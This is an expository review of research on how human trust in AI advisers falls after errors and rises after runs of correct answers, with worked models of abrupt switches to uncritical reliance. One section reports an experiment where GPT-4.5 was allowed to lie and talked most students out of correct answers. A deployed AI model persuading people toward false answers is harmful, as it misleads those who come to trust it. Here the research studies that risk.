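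It's also uncertain whether people are harsher on machines than on human experts. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments with more than 800 people, who assessed loans, simulated X-rays or chemical containers. Each participant received recommendations from an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert, and half saw one obviously wrong recommendation. In the loan task, trust averaged 77.7 out of 100 among those who saw the error and 81.5 among those who did not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop was clearer in the other two tasks. People did not forgive the human expert more readily than the AI in any of the three tasks.

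Participants trusted the human expert more than the AI throughout. In the X-ray task, average trust was 82.6 for the human and 65.7 for the AI. Rieger and colleagues note that earlier studies did not present the human adviser as an expert, which might explain why participants in those studies initially trusted the machine more. However, *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies in which people reduced the weight they gave to advice more sharply after an algorithm's error than after a human's. The evidence that errors reduce trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduce trust in machines more than in people.

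### Severe errors and late errors

Most of these experiments treat all errors alike, although a false alarm about a toy gun might affect trust differently from one about a family car. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 online participants each watched an AI classify 14 images. Some played military operators looking for security risks, while others played moderators protecting children on social media. The AI either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image. That mistake was mild or severe, and it came first, last or at a random point.

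Trust was lowest when a severe error came last, even though the AI had classified the 13 earlier images correctly. It averaged 2.72 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.35 after a mild error in the same position. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Freel and colleagues report that this drop was significant only in the military setting, where trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than with no error. The difference in the social media setting was 0.55 points, which is still large, but with only about 23 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The evidence that the effect of an error's severity depended on its timing was also weaker when the researchers left out the people who saw no errors (p = 0.08).

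Participants rated their trust only once, after the last image. Those who saw the error last gave their rating right after it, while those who saw it first watched 13 correct classifications in between. The lower rating after a late error may mean that late errors do more damage, or that trust had not yet had time to recover. Some participants described a recovery. One in the social media setting said that the AI had seemed bad after misclassifying the first image and "surprisingly really good" by the end. In the military setting, people were more likely to stay wary after a severe first error.

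Early errors mattered more in a study by Gill and colleagues, in which people repeatedly played rock-paper-scissors with advice from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. In each round, players made a first choice, saw the advice, and then kept their choice or switched. They often used the advice too little, especially after it had been wrong early on, and relied on it increasingly after early successes.

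Freel and colleagues asked for an opinion at the end, when the latest event was fresh, whereas Gill and colleagues recorded decisions round after round, so an early experience could keep affecting later ones. Gill and colleagues also found that players who rejected advice tended to reject it again, while players who accepted it reacted to how the round turned out. Those who rejected it could see in every round what they would have won by following it. People who have got into the habit of refusing advice can therefore be slow to return to it, even when they can see that it was correct.

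### Trust that recovers and trust that doesn't

In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, people's trust in a simulated plant rose steadily as they operated it, dropped when faults occurred and recovered soon afterwards. *Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, describes a similar pattern for advice from both AI and humans. Trust drops after a failure, then slowly recovers as the adviser gives correct recommendations.

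Researchers at Dalhousie University found the opposite. They asked people whether images made up of blue and orange squares had more blue or more orange, and an automated aid recommended an answer. The aid was right half the time at first and improved in steps until it was always right. People's trust in it kept falling over the 300 images, even after it had stopped making mistakes.

This result shows that improvement does not always win sceptics over. The researchers suggest that people soon learned that the aid was not worth considering and stopped checking whether it had improved. Nobody told them which answers were correct, and the colours were so evenly balanced (51 to 49) that people could hardly tell for themselves.

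However, their accuracy rose as the aid improved, which suggests that they still followed it at least sometimes. A second group used an aid that started out perfect and got worse, and their trust fell too. The tedium of 300 rounds may explain some of the decline, but it can't explain all of it, because trust rose in a later group whose aid was right 70% of the time at the start.

Two follow-up studies from the same laboratory make the original decline look less dependable. The first, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the task with 80 online participants, who this time answered both before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. Trust stayed level whether the aid improved or got worse. The rate of switching to the aid's answer rose by about two percentage points per step when the aid improved and fell by about three when it got worse.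 Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

That change in use could have happened without anyone noticing that the aid had improved. Suppose a person's first answers are right 75% of the time. When they disagree with the aid, they switch to its answer 40% of the time if they are wrong and 30% if they are right, because people tend to feel less sure when they are wrong. While the aid is right half the time, the person is right in three quarters of the disagreements and switches in 32.5% of them. Once the aid is perfect, the person is wrong in every disagreement and switches in 40%. They use the aid more, although their opinion of it hasn't changed. This is only a possible explanation, and the researchers doubt that participants could judge their own answers well.

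The second follow-up, Holland and Neyedli's (2025) *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, tested whether trust would follow the aid's reliability if people knew when the aid was right. The 80 participants learned the correct answer after every image, but trust still stayed level in both groups. It was lower throughout among those whose aid had started at 50%, though that difference is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test seems to have treated repeated ratings by the same people as if they came from different people. Since trust didn't rise as the aid improved, even with this feedback, missing feedback can't fully explain the original result.

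The aid's initial quality is a better candidate. When a question has two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues put the threshold between falling and rising trust at about 70% accuracy, and the Dalhousie group whose aid started at 70% fits this. Their trust rose until the aid became perfect, then levelled off. Lee and Moray's plant also worked reasonably well from the start, and the advisers in Rieger and colleagues' experiments were right at least 90% of the time. People in those studies had some reason to treat an error as an exception.

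A good first impression doesn't fully explain the results. During the first 50 images, people whose aid was right 70% of the time trusted it less than the other group trusted an aid that was right half the time. The 70% group also took part later, in a separate experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Trust may be harder to regain outside the laboratory. The Dalhousie participants saw a recommendation on every image whether they wanted it or not, but a doctor who gives up on a poor diagnostic tool may stop opening it and never see that a later version is better. That doctor could stay sceptical for years without having judged the current version, and might change their mind quickly once an employer required them to use it.

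### Professionals and their own mistakes

None of the experiments on errors in this section recruited people for their professional expertise. Members of the public played the admissions officers, military operators and loan assessors. Experts might react differently, because they are surer of their own judgment and can recognise some errors without being told.

Greater confidence in their own judgment could make experts quicker to abandon an AI. Dietvorst and colleagues varied how close a forecast had to come to the truth to earn a bonus. When the bonus was easier to earn, participants became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often, although their confidence in the model hardly changed. Experts often find their work easier than outsiders do, so they might drop an AI after an error that barely lowered their opinion of it. Dietvorst and colleagues also cite a 1986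 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a decision rule and did worse as a result.

Research in working settings is scarce, but Gill and colleagues describe two relevant studies. In one, store managers kept their initial attitude to an algorithm even after following its advice turned out well. In the other, people with diabetes relied more on algorithmic advice after making mistakes of their own. The patients were not medical experts, but they regularly made decisions about their own illness. These studies suggest that an expert's trust may depend as much on how their own judgments turn out as on the AI's performance.

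Experts' ability to recognise errors could either protect or reduce their trust in an AI. A radiologist may forgive an AI for missing a faint shadow, knowing that most colleagues would have missed it too. But the radiologist will also notice mistakes that a layperson would overlook. Without a biopsy or another independent result, they may also count the AI as wrong whenever it disagrees with them, even when it is right.

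## How trust rises after a run of correct advice

Correct advice can win over a sceptic only if the sceptic finds out that it was correct. At work, this may take months or never happen, but in an experiment researchers can control who finds out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with a chatbot that had a fixed record and argued for its answers in conversation. They told only some participants how well it was doing.

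### Four right answers, then a wrong one

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated how sure they were of each answer. Every question had two options and most were tricky. One asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward too). The students got 49% right, about the same as chance.

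Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The conversations averaged six messages and little more than a minute. After each one, the student answered the question again and then learned the correct answer.

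The student had felt sure of their answers to the first four questions, but only two were correct. The adviser agreed with two of the answers and disagreed with the other two. Jones and colleagues chose confident answers because people might learn most about an adviser when it correctly disagrees with an answer they were sure of. The fifth question was one the student had felt least sure about, and the adviser always disagreed with their answer.

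The table gives the share of disagreements in which students switched to the adviser's answer:

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

The groups differed from the start partly because one adviser defended true answers and another defended false ones. The change from the first conversation to the fourth shows what the students learned, though each of those figures rests on only about 20 disagreements. The bottom two rows probably jump at the fifth conversation because the question was harder, and people gave way more easily when they were unsure.

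In about half of the fifth conversations, the adviser argued for a false answer. When it had been right four times before, it talked students out of the correct answer in 23 of 24 such cases (96%). The sample is small, and the students' average confidence on the fifth question was only 21%. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students would have switched by chance, which is still far below the observed 96%.

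### Learning about the source without sorting its arguments

In the fifth conversation, students accepted 76% of the adviser's true answers and 82% of its false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues had expected the adviser to be more persuasive when it argued for the truth, since a false answer is harder to defend without a contradiction or a reasoning error.

The result is clearest for the adviser with the perfect record. The published percentages imply that students followed its correct advice in 15 of 16 cases and its wrong advice in 23 of 24. That is 94% adoption of correct advice and 4% resistance to wrong advice, which add up to 98%, about what someone would score by accepting nearly everything without reading it. On these questions, at least, the students were accepting its advice uncritically within five conversations.

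They had learned from the feedback how often this adviser was right, but this didn't help them judge the particular argument in front of them.

Students whose adviser had been right half the time may have looked harder at what it said. By the same arithmetic, they followed 20 of 23 correct answers (87%) and 15 of 21 wrong ones (71%), so the shares of correct answers followed and wrong answers rejected add up to about 116%. With so few cases, the gap between 87% and 71% could be due to chance. However, arguing for the truth shifted students' confidence significantly more in this group than in the group whose adviser had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues had predicted this because they reasoned that a record that gives no guidance leaves people to judge each claim for themselves. They treat the result cautiously because truth made no difference overall.

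Truth did matter when people were confident. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the true answer raised the chatbot's success rate by about 1 percentage point against people who were 50% confident and about 17 points against people who were 90% confident. Almost all of that difference came from people who were confident and right, against whom the chatbot's estimated success rate fell from 82% to 60% as their confidence rose. People who were confident and wrong gave way nearly as often as people who were unsure.

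This is encouraging for experts, who are more often confident and right than students are. But confidence alone was a poor guide, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but the chatbot persuaded them just as often. Only 3% of these self-ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about professionals. In the first three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted the chatbot's persuasion somewhat better.

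### When nobody reveals the answer

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students but didn't show them the correct answers. This time the adviser's record made no difference. In the fifth conversation, students switched to its answer 90% of the time if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if always wrong. Their willingness to follow it didn't change over the first four conversations either.

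The students could partly tell when the adviser was wrong. In the first conversation, it persuaded 88% of those who disagreed with it when its answer was true and 54% when its answer was false. Afterwards, students rated the always-right adviser as having made fewer errors than the other two. Yet those who had resisted a false claim later believed the same adviser as readily as anyone else did. By Sperber and colleagues' account, these students should have responded to the contradiction by giving up either their old belief or some confidence in the adviser, but many seem to have kept both. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

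Because the first two experiments took place at different times, a third randomly assigned 420 students to learn the correct answers or not. It also made the adviser's task much harder on the last question by using the one each student had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser argued for the wrong answer with half the students. The other half had no conversation and saw only a line stating what the correct answer supposedly was, with no reasons.

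The table shows how many gave up their correct answer:

| | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint, correct answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

Two thirds of the students in the top left cell abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of, after exchanging a few messages with an adviser they knew had been right four times. Among students who had not learned that the adviser was right, 38% did so. Jones and colleagues didn't test this difference separately, but with around 50 students in each group, a gap of 29 points is unlikely to be due to chance. It is the clearest sign in the four experiments that a confirmed record can raise reliance as well as keep it from falling.

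A record of confirmed correct advice made even bare hints, which offer no argument, more persuasive. On the measure that Jones and colleagues had chosen in advance, the record helped hints and conversations to a similar degree, though a second measure, the shift in students' confidence, suggested a somewhat larger effect in conversation. A simple explanation is that students learned to treat the adviser's answer as a good predictor of the truth, and that the arguments in conversation made the advice more persuasive still.

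Arguments also gave students something to check. During the first four rounds without feedback, the chatbot persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer in conversation and 48% when it argued for a false one. With bare hints, the figures were 25% and 32%, so students couldn't tell true from false at all. Part of the advantage in conversation may have arisen because the chatbot sometimes gave up on a false answer when a student pushed back. Some of it probably arose because students who knew enough checked the content. By the last round, though, the students who knew their adviser had a perfect record mostly accepted a false argument.

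### A record helps a chatbot more than a person

The fourth experiment used American adults recruited online instead of students, and 263 of them made the decisions. Their adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and it was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. Everyone learned the correct answers. The last question was again one people felt sure about, but this time the adviser was right about it half the time.

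After a perfect record, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people, compared with 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one, a difference that could be due to chance. People were not told whether their adviser was a machine, but 94% of those advised by GPT-5 guessed that it was.

Jones and colleagues mention the possibility that people expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so give more weight to its past successes. This resembles the all-or-none view of machines described in the previous section. They also suggest, more mundanely, that the human advisers explained their answers badly. These advisers were ordinary participants defending assigned answers. Even when the assigned answer was true, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Someone who hears a correct answer supported by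 false statements may attribute it to luck.

An experiment that removed the explanations supports the second account. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. One group was told that the records were an AI's predictions of share prices, another that they were a person's predictions, and a third that they came from rolls of dice. All three groups saw the same 24 records and decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success.

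When five or six of the eight past predictions had succeeded, about 80% of people relied on the next one, whether it came from an AI or a person. When only two or three had succeeded, slightly more than 20% did. For dice, the share rose only from about 40% to 65%. The main statistical analysis found that people reacted slightly more strongly to human records than to AI records, the opposite of what the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues would suggest. So people don't seem to give a good record more weight simply because it is an AI's, though they may do so when the adviser can also explain its advice well, as current chatbots can.

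The order of the successes hardly mattered. People were no more willing, and perhaps slightly less willing, to rely on the AI's next prediction when its record ended with at least four successes in a row than when the same number of successes was spread differently. They seem to have reacted to the overall share of successes. If experts judge in the same way, old failures would keep lowering their trust in an AI until it had enough successes to outweigh them, unless the expert decided to judge a new version separately.

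### Reliance that was high from the start

These results can't easily explain how a sceptic changes, because most of the participants were not sceptical to begin with. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any track record. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which was not a reliable increase.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because the adviser's answers in the first conversation were more often true. In a better-matched comparison, the adviser's success rose from 74% to 90%, a statistically significant increase, though a further check weakened this result. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it when they learn of errors. Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer likewise found in *Trust in Interactions with AI Systems* that most people choosing between lotteries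 were happy from the start to let an algorithm choose for them if it picked the option with the highest average payoff. They tended to stay with that decision from round to round.

Kahr et al. did find that trust rose over a series of cases when the AI was accurate. They asked people to estimate prison sentences in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with the AI's advice. People who trusted the AI more in one round relied on it more in later rounds, and those who relied on it more also trusted it more later.

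The participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were students, aged about 21 on average, and, in the fourth experiment, adults from an online panel, aged 37 on average. None were sceptical experts, and none earned more for a correct answer. The dermatologists described earlier, who seldom followed even correct advice, started with a very different level of trust.

A sceptic's trust has far more room to rise, and the third experiment suggests that confirmed successes can matter a good deal when people start out sure of themselves, as experts often do. But we can only infer that a professional who rejects nearly everything would follow the same path. Every participant had to hold all five conversations, whereas a sceptic at work can decline to start one. Refusing advice can also become a habit, as it did for some of Gill and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors players.

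Five conversations in one sitting also poorly represent months of use, and longer experiments are rare. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed 401 people who made financial predictions over 18 days and found that they tended to use an algorithm's advice less when it was inaccurate.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Many professionals seldom learn the right answer quickly, and some never learn it. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, will not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Without quick feedback, people need another way to judge an adviser, and they might go by how often it agrees with them.

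In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested this before chatbots were in common use, with a model that gave yes-or-no predictions and no reasons. The 301 participants had to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Three versions of the model matched the usual human answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of the first 20 cases, which were chosen because people felt confident about them. Each version was right in 70% of those cases. Participants received no feedback. They then worked through ten harder cases in which all three versions gave the same advice.

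People whose model had agreed with them most relied on it most. When they disagreed with it in the harder cases, they switched to its answer more often than people in the low-agreement group did, by about half a standard deviation. This was true whether the model was right or wrong. They also thought it was more accurate and competent, although it was no more accurate.

In a second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. Their reliance on the model then followed that figure, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer had a detectable effect. In a third experiment, again without feedback, disagreement on cases that people felt sure about reduced their reliance, but only if the model had otherwise agreed with them on such cases.

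Using agreement in this way is less foolish than it sounds. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is right with probability p and an adviser with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

An expert who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser in 82% of cases and with a 60% accurate one in 58%, a gap large enough to notice. An expert who is right 70% of the time will agree with the same two advisers in 66% and 54% of cases. Someone who is only guessing will agree with every adviser half the time, and so can learn nothing about an adviser's accuracy from how often they agree.

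This limits what the no-feedback results of Jones and colleagues imply for experts. In their first three experiments, students had answered exactly half of the first four questions correctly, and the adviser agreed with them on exactly half, however accurate it was. Students therefore could not judge the adviser's accuracy by how often it agreed with them. A competent professional who works with an AI on familiar cases would learn more from its agreement.

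The formula fails when the errors are not independent. An AI that has learned from the judgments of the expert's own profession may share its blind spots. If an expert and an AI are both right 90% of the time and make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every case, and the expert will have no reason to suspect that one answer in ten is wrong. An equally accurate AI whose errors were independent of the expert's would be much more useful, but it would disagree with the expert in 18% of cases and so seem less reliable.

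A run of correct advice also affects which adviser people choose to consult. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments with 360 people, who got to know two computerised advisers and then chose which one to consult. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, or whether historical events came before or after a given year. Given a choice between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, participants who had received feedback overwhelmingly picked the accurate one. Without feedback, preferences varied widely between people. Participants could still tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones to some extent, but they leaned towards the one that agreed with them.

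A sceptical expert who gets no feedback might come to trust an AI because it keeps confirming what the expert already thinks. While that trust was forming, the expert would rarely have to weigh an opposing argument and so would get little practice at it.

### Better most of the time

Even with complete feedback, people might learn an adviser's average value, or only which adviser does better more often. An adviser that is usually slightly better than another but occasionally much worse can have the lower average value.

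*Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 people. In the first, experienced participants gave advice on choices between lotteries. They leaned towards the option that usually pays better, even where its average payoff is lower. In the other four, participants chose repeatedly between lotteries whose odds they didn't know, and could learn whether to follow this human advice or an algorithm's. Some versions of the algorithm aimed for the highest average payoff, and others for the option that usually pays better.

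People came to prefer whichever adviser leaned more strongly towards the option that usually does better. It made little difference whether that adviser was the human or the algorithm, and the experience often reversed people's initial preference. The effect depended on how easily they could tell which adviser was winning more often.

If adviser A beats adviser B by one point in 19 cases out of 20 and loses by 40 points in the other, A ends up 21 points behind over 20 typical cases. Someone who compares the two over ten cases has a 60% chance of never seeing A lose, and someone who sees it lose once has still seen it win nine times. Either person could reasonably report that A is usually better, even though both would be worse off following it.

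An AI can handle routine questions well and still occasionally make a dangerous mistake. A hospital pharmacist might find that it answers dosing questions a little better than a colleague does, week after week, and come to prefer it on that record. The record would be accurate but almost useless for judging the risk of a rare tenfold overdose, because an AI that makes such an error once in 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of giving 100 answers without one. Once a run of good answers has removed the pharmacist's distrust, the pharmacist will catch that error only by reading the answer.

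A severe error may weigh more heavily once somebody has seen it, as it did in Freel and colleagues' experiment. Participants could recognise a blunder immediately, whereas a poor lottery result may look like bad luck. So experts might abandon an AI quickly after a disaster, but this would not protect them from the first one.

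## How gradual learning can produce an abrupt switch

A person's opinion of an AI can change a little with every answer while their behaviour stays the same, until one more answer changes the behaviour completely. Nobody seems to have recorded an individual expert doing this with AI advice, but a simple model shows how it could happen.

### The seventeenth correct answer

Suppose an expert keeps a running estimate of how often an AI is right:

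expected AI accuracy = (S × p0 + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

Here p0 is the accuracy the expert expected of the AI at the start, and S is the strength of that expectation, measured in answers. With p0 = 0.6 and S = 10, the expert begins as if they had already seen ten answers, six of them right. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses this rule as a benchmark for ideal learning. It sets S to 10 for many participants whose own S couldn't be estimated, so that value is a convention.

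The expert also needs a rule for acting on the estimate. A natural one is to follow the AI whenever its expected accuracy exceeds one's own. On questions with two possible answers, this is the best way to settle disagreements if the expert's errors and the AI's are independent and the expert knows nothing else about the answer. An expert who is right 85% of the time would then behave as follows:

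| What the expert has seen | Expected AI accuracy | Whose answer the expert uses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6/10 = 0.600 | Own |
| 1 correct answer | 7/11 = 0.636 | Own |
| 16 correct answers | 22/26 = 0.846 | Own |
| 17 correct answers | 23/27 = 0.852 | The AI's |
| 17 correct answers, then 1 error | 23/28 = 0.821 | Own |
| 100 correct answers | 106/110 = 0.964 | The AI's |
| 100 correct answers, then 14 errors | 106/124 = 0.855 | The AI's |
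| 100 correct answers, then 15 errors | 106/125 = 0.848 | Own |

The expert rejects all of the AI's advice through the first 16 correct answers, then switches to following all of it at the 17th. That answer raises the estimate by only about half a percentage point, compared with 3.6 points for the first.

If a is the expert's own accuracy, the expert switches once the AI has given more than S × (a − p0) / (1 − a) correct answers in a row, which is 16.7 here. Each error adds a / (1 − a), or about 5.7, to the number of correct answers required, so an expert who goes back to their own judgment after one error needs six more correct answers to switch again. An AI that is right 90% of the time, with its errors evenly spread, would still reach the threshold after about 50 answers, even though the expert had seen five errors.

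The switch is therefore easy to undo at first but hard to undo later. An early error restores the old distrust, much as visible errors reduced trust in the experiments described earlier. After 100 correct answers, the expert would keep accepting the AI's advice through 14 consecutive failures.

The calculation does not include the expert's ability to judge content. Two people who are each right 85% of the time on their own will switch at the same answer, even if one can refute a bad argument in seconds and the other can't follow it at all.

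### What content checking changes

Now suppose the same expert checks each answer for flaws, finding one in 60% of the AI's wrong answers and mistakenly thinking they have found one in 10% of its correct answers. (These rates are invented, and the expert is assumed to know them.) At the start, the expert's odds that the AI is right are 6 to 4. Finding a flaw divides the odds by six, and finding none multiplies them by 2.25. The expert follows the AI if the resulting odds are better than the odds that their own answer is right, which are 85 to 15.

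| Correct answers in a row so far | If the expert finds no flaw | If the expert finds a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Keeps own answer | Keeps own answer |
| 5 to 130 | Follows the AI | Keeps own answer |
| 131 or more | Follows the AI | Follows the AI |

The expert now switches twice instead of once. After five correct answers, rather than 17, the expert starts using the AI but still rejects answers that look wrong. This selective discounting lasts until the AI has given 131 correct answers. By then the expert trusts the AI so much that an apparent flaw seems more likely to be the expert's own mistake, and the expert accepts the answer anyway. Checking can no longer change the decision, so an expert who reasons this way has no reason to keep checking.

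The length of the middle period depends mostly on how often the expert mistakenly finds flaws in correct answers. If this happened with only 1% of correct answers, it would take more than 1,300 correct answers in a row to override a flaw. If it never happened, as when a calculation plainly contradicts itself, no number of correct answers would be enough.

An expert who keeps a separate track record for each kind of question will switch separately on each. If the physician who asks an AI about drug doses and rare diseases keeps one record for both, 17 correct answers about doses will lead her to follow the AI on rare diseases too, where she has never seen it tested. With two records, she would switch on doses alone. Someone who kept ten records would make ten small switches at different times, so their overall use of the AI might appear to grow steadily, but within each kind of question they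 would still go from accepting nothing to accepting everything.

People seem to do something in between. *The Belief Update Gate* used data from an earlier experiment with 240 American adults, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). Participants used one simulated AI for three tasks, in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions, and for each one participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, then learned the correct answer. People whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task had an opinion 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

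Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as a departure from rational learning, because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, since an AI's success at one task is some evidence of how well its developers built the whole system. If the physician carried over her opinion at that rate, 17 correct answers about doses would raise her opinion of the AI on rare diseases by 8 to 10 points. That wouldn't be enough to make her switch on rare diseases, but she would then need only about 11 correct answers about them to do so, instead of 17.

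### All automatic or all manual

The threshold rule has a longer history in research on factory control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant could leave its controllers on automatic or run them by hand. The operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model combining these ratings with each operator's standing bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the three controllers.

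Lee and Moray (1994) tied operators' choice between automatic and manual control to their trust in the automation minus their self-confidence. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) reports that operators in that study tended to use only automatic control when trust was higher and only manual control when self-confidence was higher. They seldom used the automation for just part of a trial. Their behaviour also had some inertia, because it depended partly on what they had done before.

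Gao and Lee built that inertia into a model. In simplified form:

trust now = (1 − s) × trust before + s × believed capability of the automation + random noise

preference = trust − self-confidence

Self-confidence follows the same kind of equation as trust, and both change slowly when s is small. Operators switch to automatic control when their preference rises above a threshold θ, and to manual control when it falls below −θ. Between the two thresholds, they stay in their current mode.

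Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated juice plant in four-minute trials, while faults of increasing size affected either automatic or manual control. People usually spent all or none of a trial in automatic control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance. In one condition, removing the threshold reduced this from 79% to 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching between automatic and manual control. These figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, since Gao and Lee chose its settings partly by searching for a good fit.

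Reluctance to change habits delays uncritical acceptance and then helps to preserve it. In the worked example, suppose the expert starts following the AI only when its expected accuracy is more than five points above their own, and stops only when it is more than five points below. With this gap between the two thresholds, the switch would take 31 correct answers instead of 17, and reversing it would take six straight errors instead of one.

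Averaging over many people can hide these abrupt switches. Five experts who are right 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the time, and who otherwise follow the original rule, would switch after 7, 11, 17, 31 and 71 correct answers respectively. Their average use of the AI would climb from 0% to 100% over 71 answers, even though each expert would go straight from never following it to always following it.

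But controlling a plant differs from taking advice, because the operators had to choose between two modes and the automation gave them no argument to examine. The rule did much worse in a task closer to advice-taking. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort intact products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen. Half had help from an alarm system that was right 90% of the time, and half from one that was right 70% of the time. The researchers had adjusted the task so that people working alone would be right between 70% and 90% of the time.

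By the threshold rule, students who judged the systems correctly should have followed the better one and ignored the worse one. Instead they used the better one too little and also used the worse one. Those who trusted their system more relied on it more, but confidence in their own judgment had no effect on reliance. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of the better system without reducing their use of the worse one. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students thought of the work as teamwork and gave the system a share of it. This can be sensible, because two imperfect judgments can be better together than either is alone. People who divide the work this way would gradually come to rely on a good AI.

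Biswas and colleagues also found that people's opinion of the AI predicted their choices better than their self-confidence did. It is unclear whether self-confidence had any separate effect, because the paper's abstract reports one and its introduction reports none. So the evidence is stronger for the model's assumption that people consider how accurate they expect the AI to be than for its assumption that they compare this with their own accuracy.

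Psychologists also use "threshold" to mean the amount of evidence a person needs before settling a single question. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked people to agree or disagree with advice about whether an X-ray showed a fracture. In their first experiment, 46 participants took 90 milliseconds longer when the advice carried an AI label, a delay the researchers attributed to a higher threshold, based on their model. The label didn't measurably change how often participants agreed. They accepted 82% of correct advice and 26% of wrong advice, so they were clearly looking at the X-rays. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra caution toward AI-labeled advice would fade after a long run of correct advice.

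### Opinions that seem to stand still

The model's expert revises their estimate after every answer, but real people often appear not to. In the 7,200 trials that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. In 67.3% of trials, the rating didn't change after they learned whether the AI had been right. In 76.4%, it changed by less than five points.

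The original analysis found that, on average, people revised their ratings about half as much as ideal learning requires. In the worked example, learning at half speed would put the switch at the 34th correct answer and leave it just as abrupt. The reanalysis shows that this average combines many ratings that didn't change with a smaller number that did. Those that did changed by about 95% of the ideal amount. Biswas and colleagues warn that this figure doesn't prove people learn almost perfectly, because it leaves out every rating that didn't change.

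The unmoved ratings also do not prove that people failed to learn. People may round their ratings, ignore small changes or get tired of moving the slider. Suppose the expert in the worked example learns exactly as the formula says but rounds every rating to the nearest five. Over 17 correct answers, the rating would change only five times, after the 1st, 3rd, 5th, 8th and 13th. It would not change after the other 12 (71%), even though the underlying estimate rose every time. The rating would still be 85 after the 17th answer, when the expert begins to follow everything, so a researcher relying on the ratings would see no change of opinion at the switch.

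But rounding can't explain why some participants kept the same rating through all 30 trials. The AI's results differed from their expectations as much as from other participants', yet their ratings at the end of a task were further from its true accuracy (off by 29.5 points on average, against 21.1 for the others). An ideal learner who started at 60% with S = 10 would have dropped to 45% after ten grammar questions, and rounding would not hide a drop that large. These participants either did not learn or did not report what they had learned.

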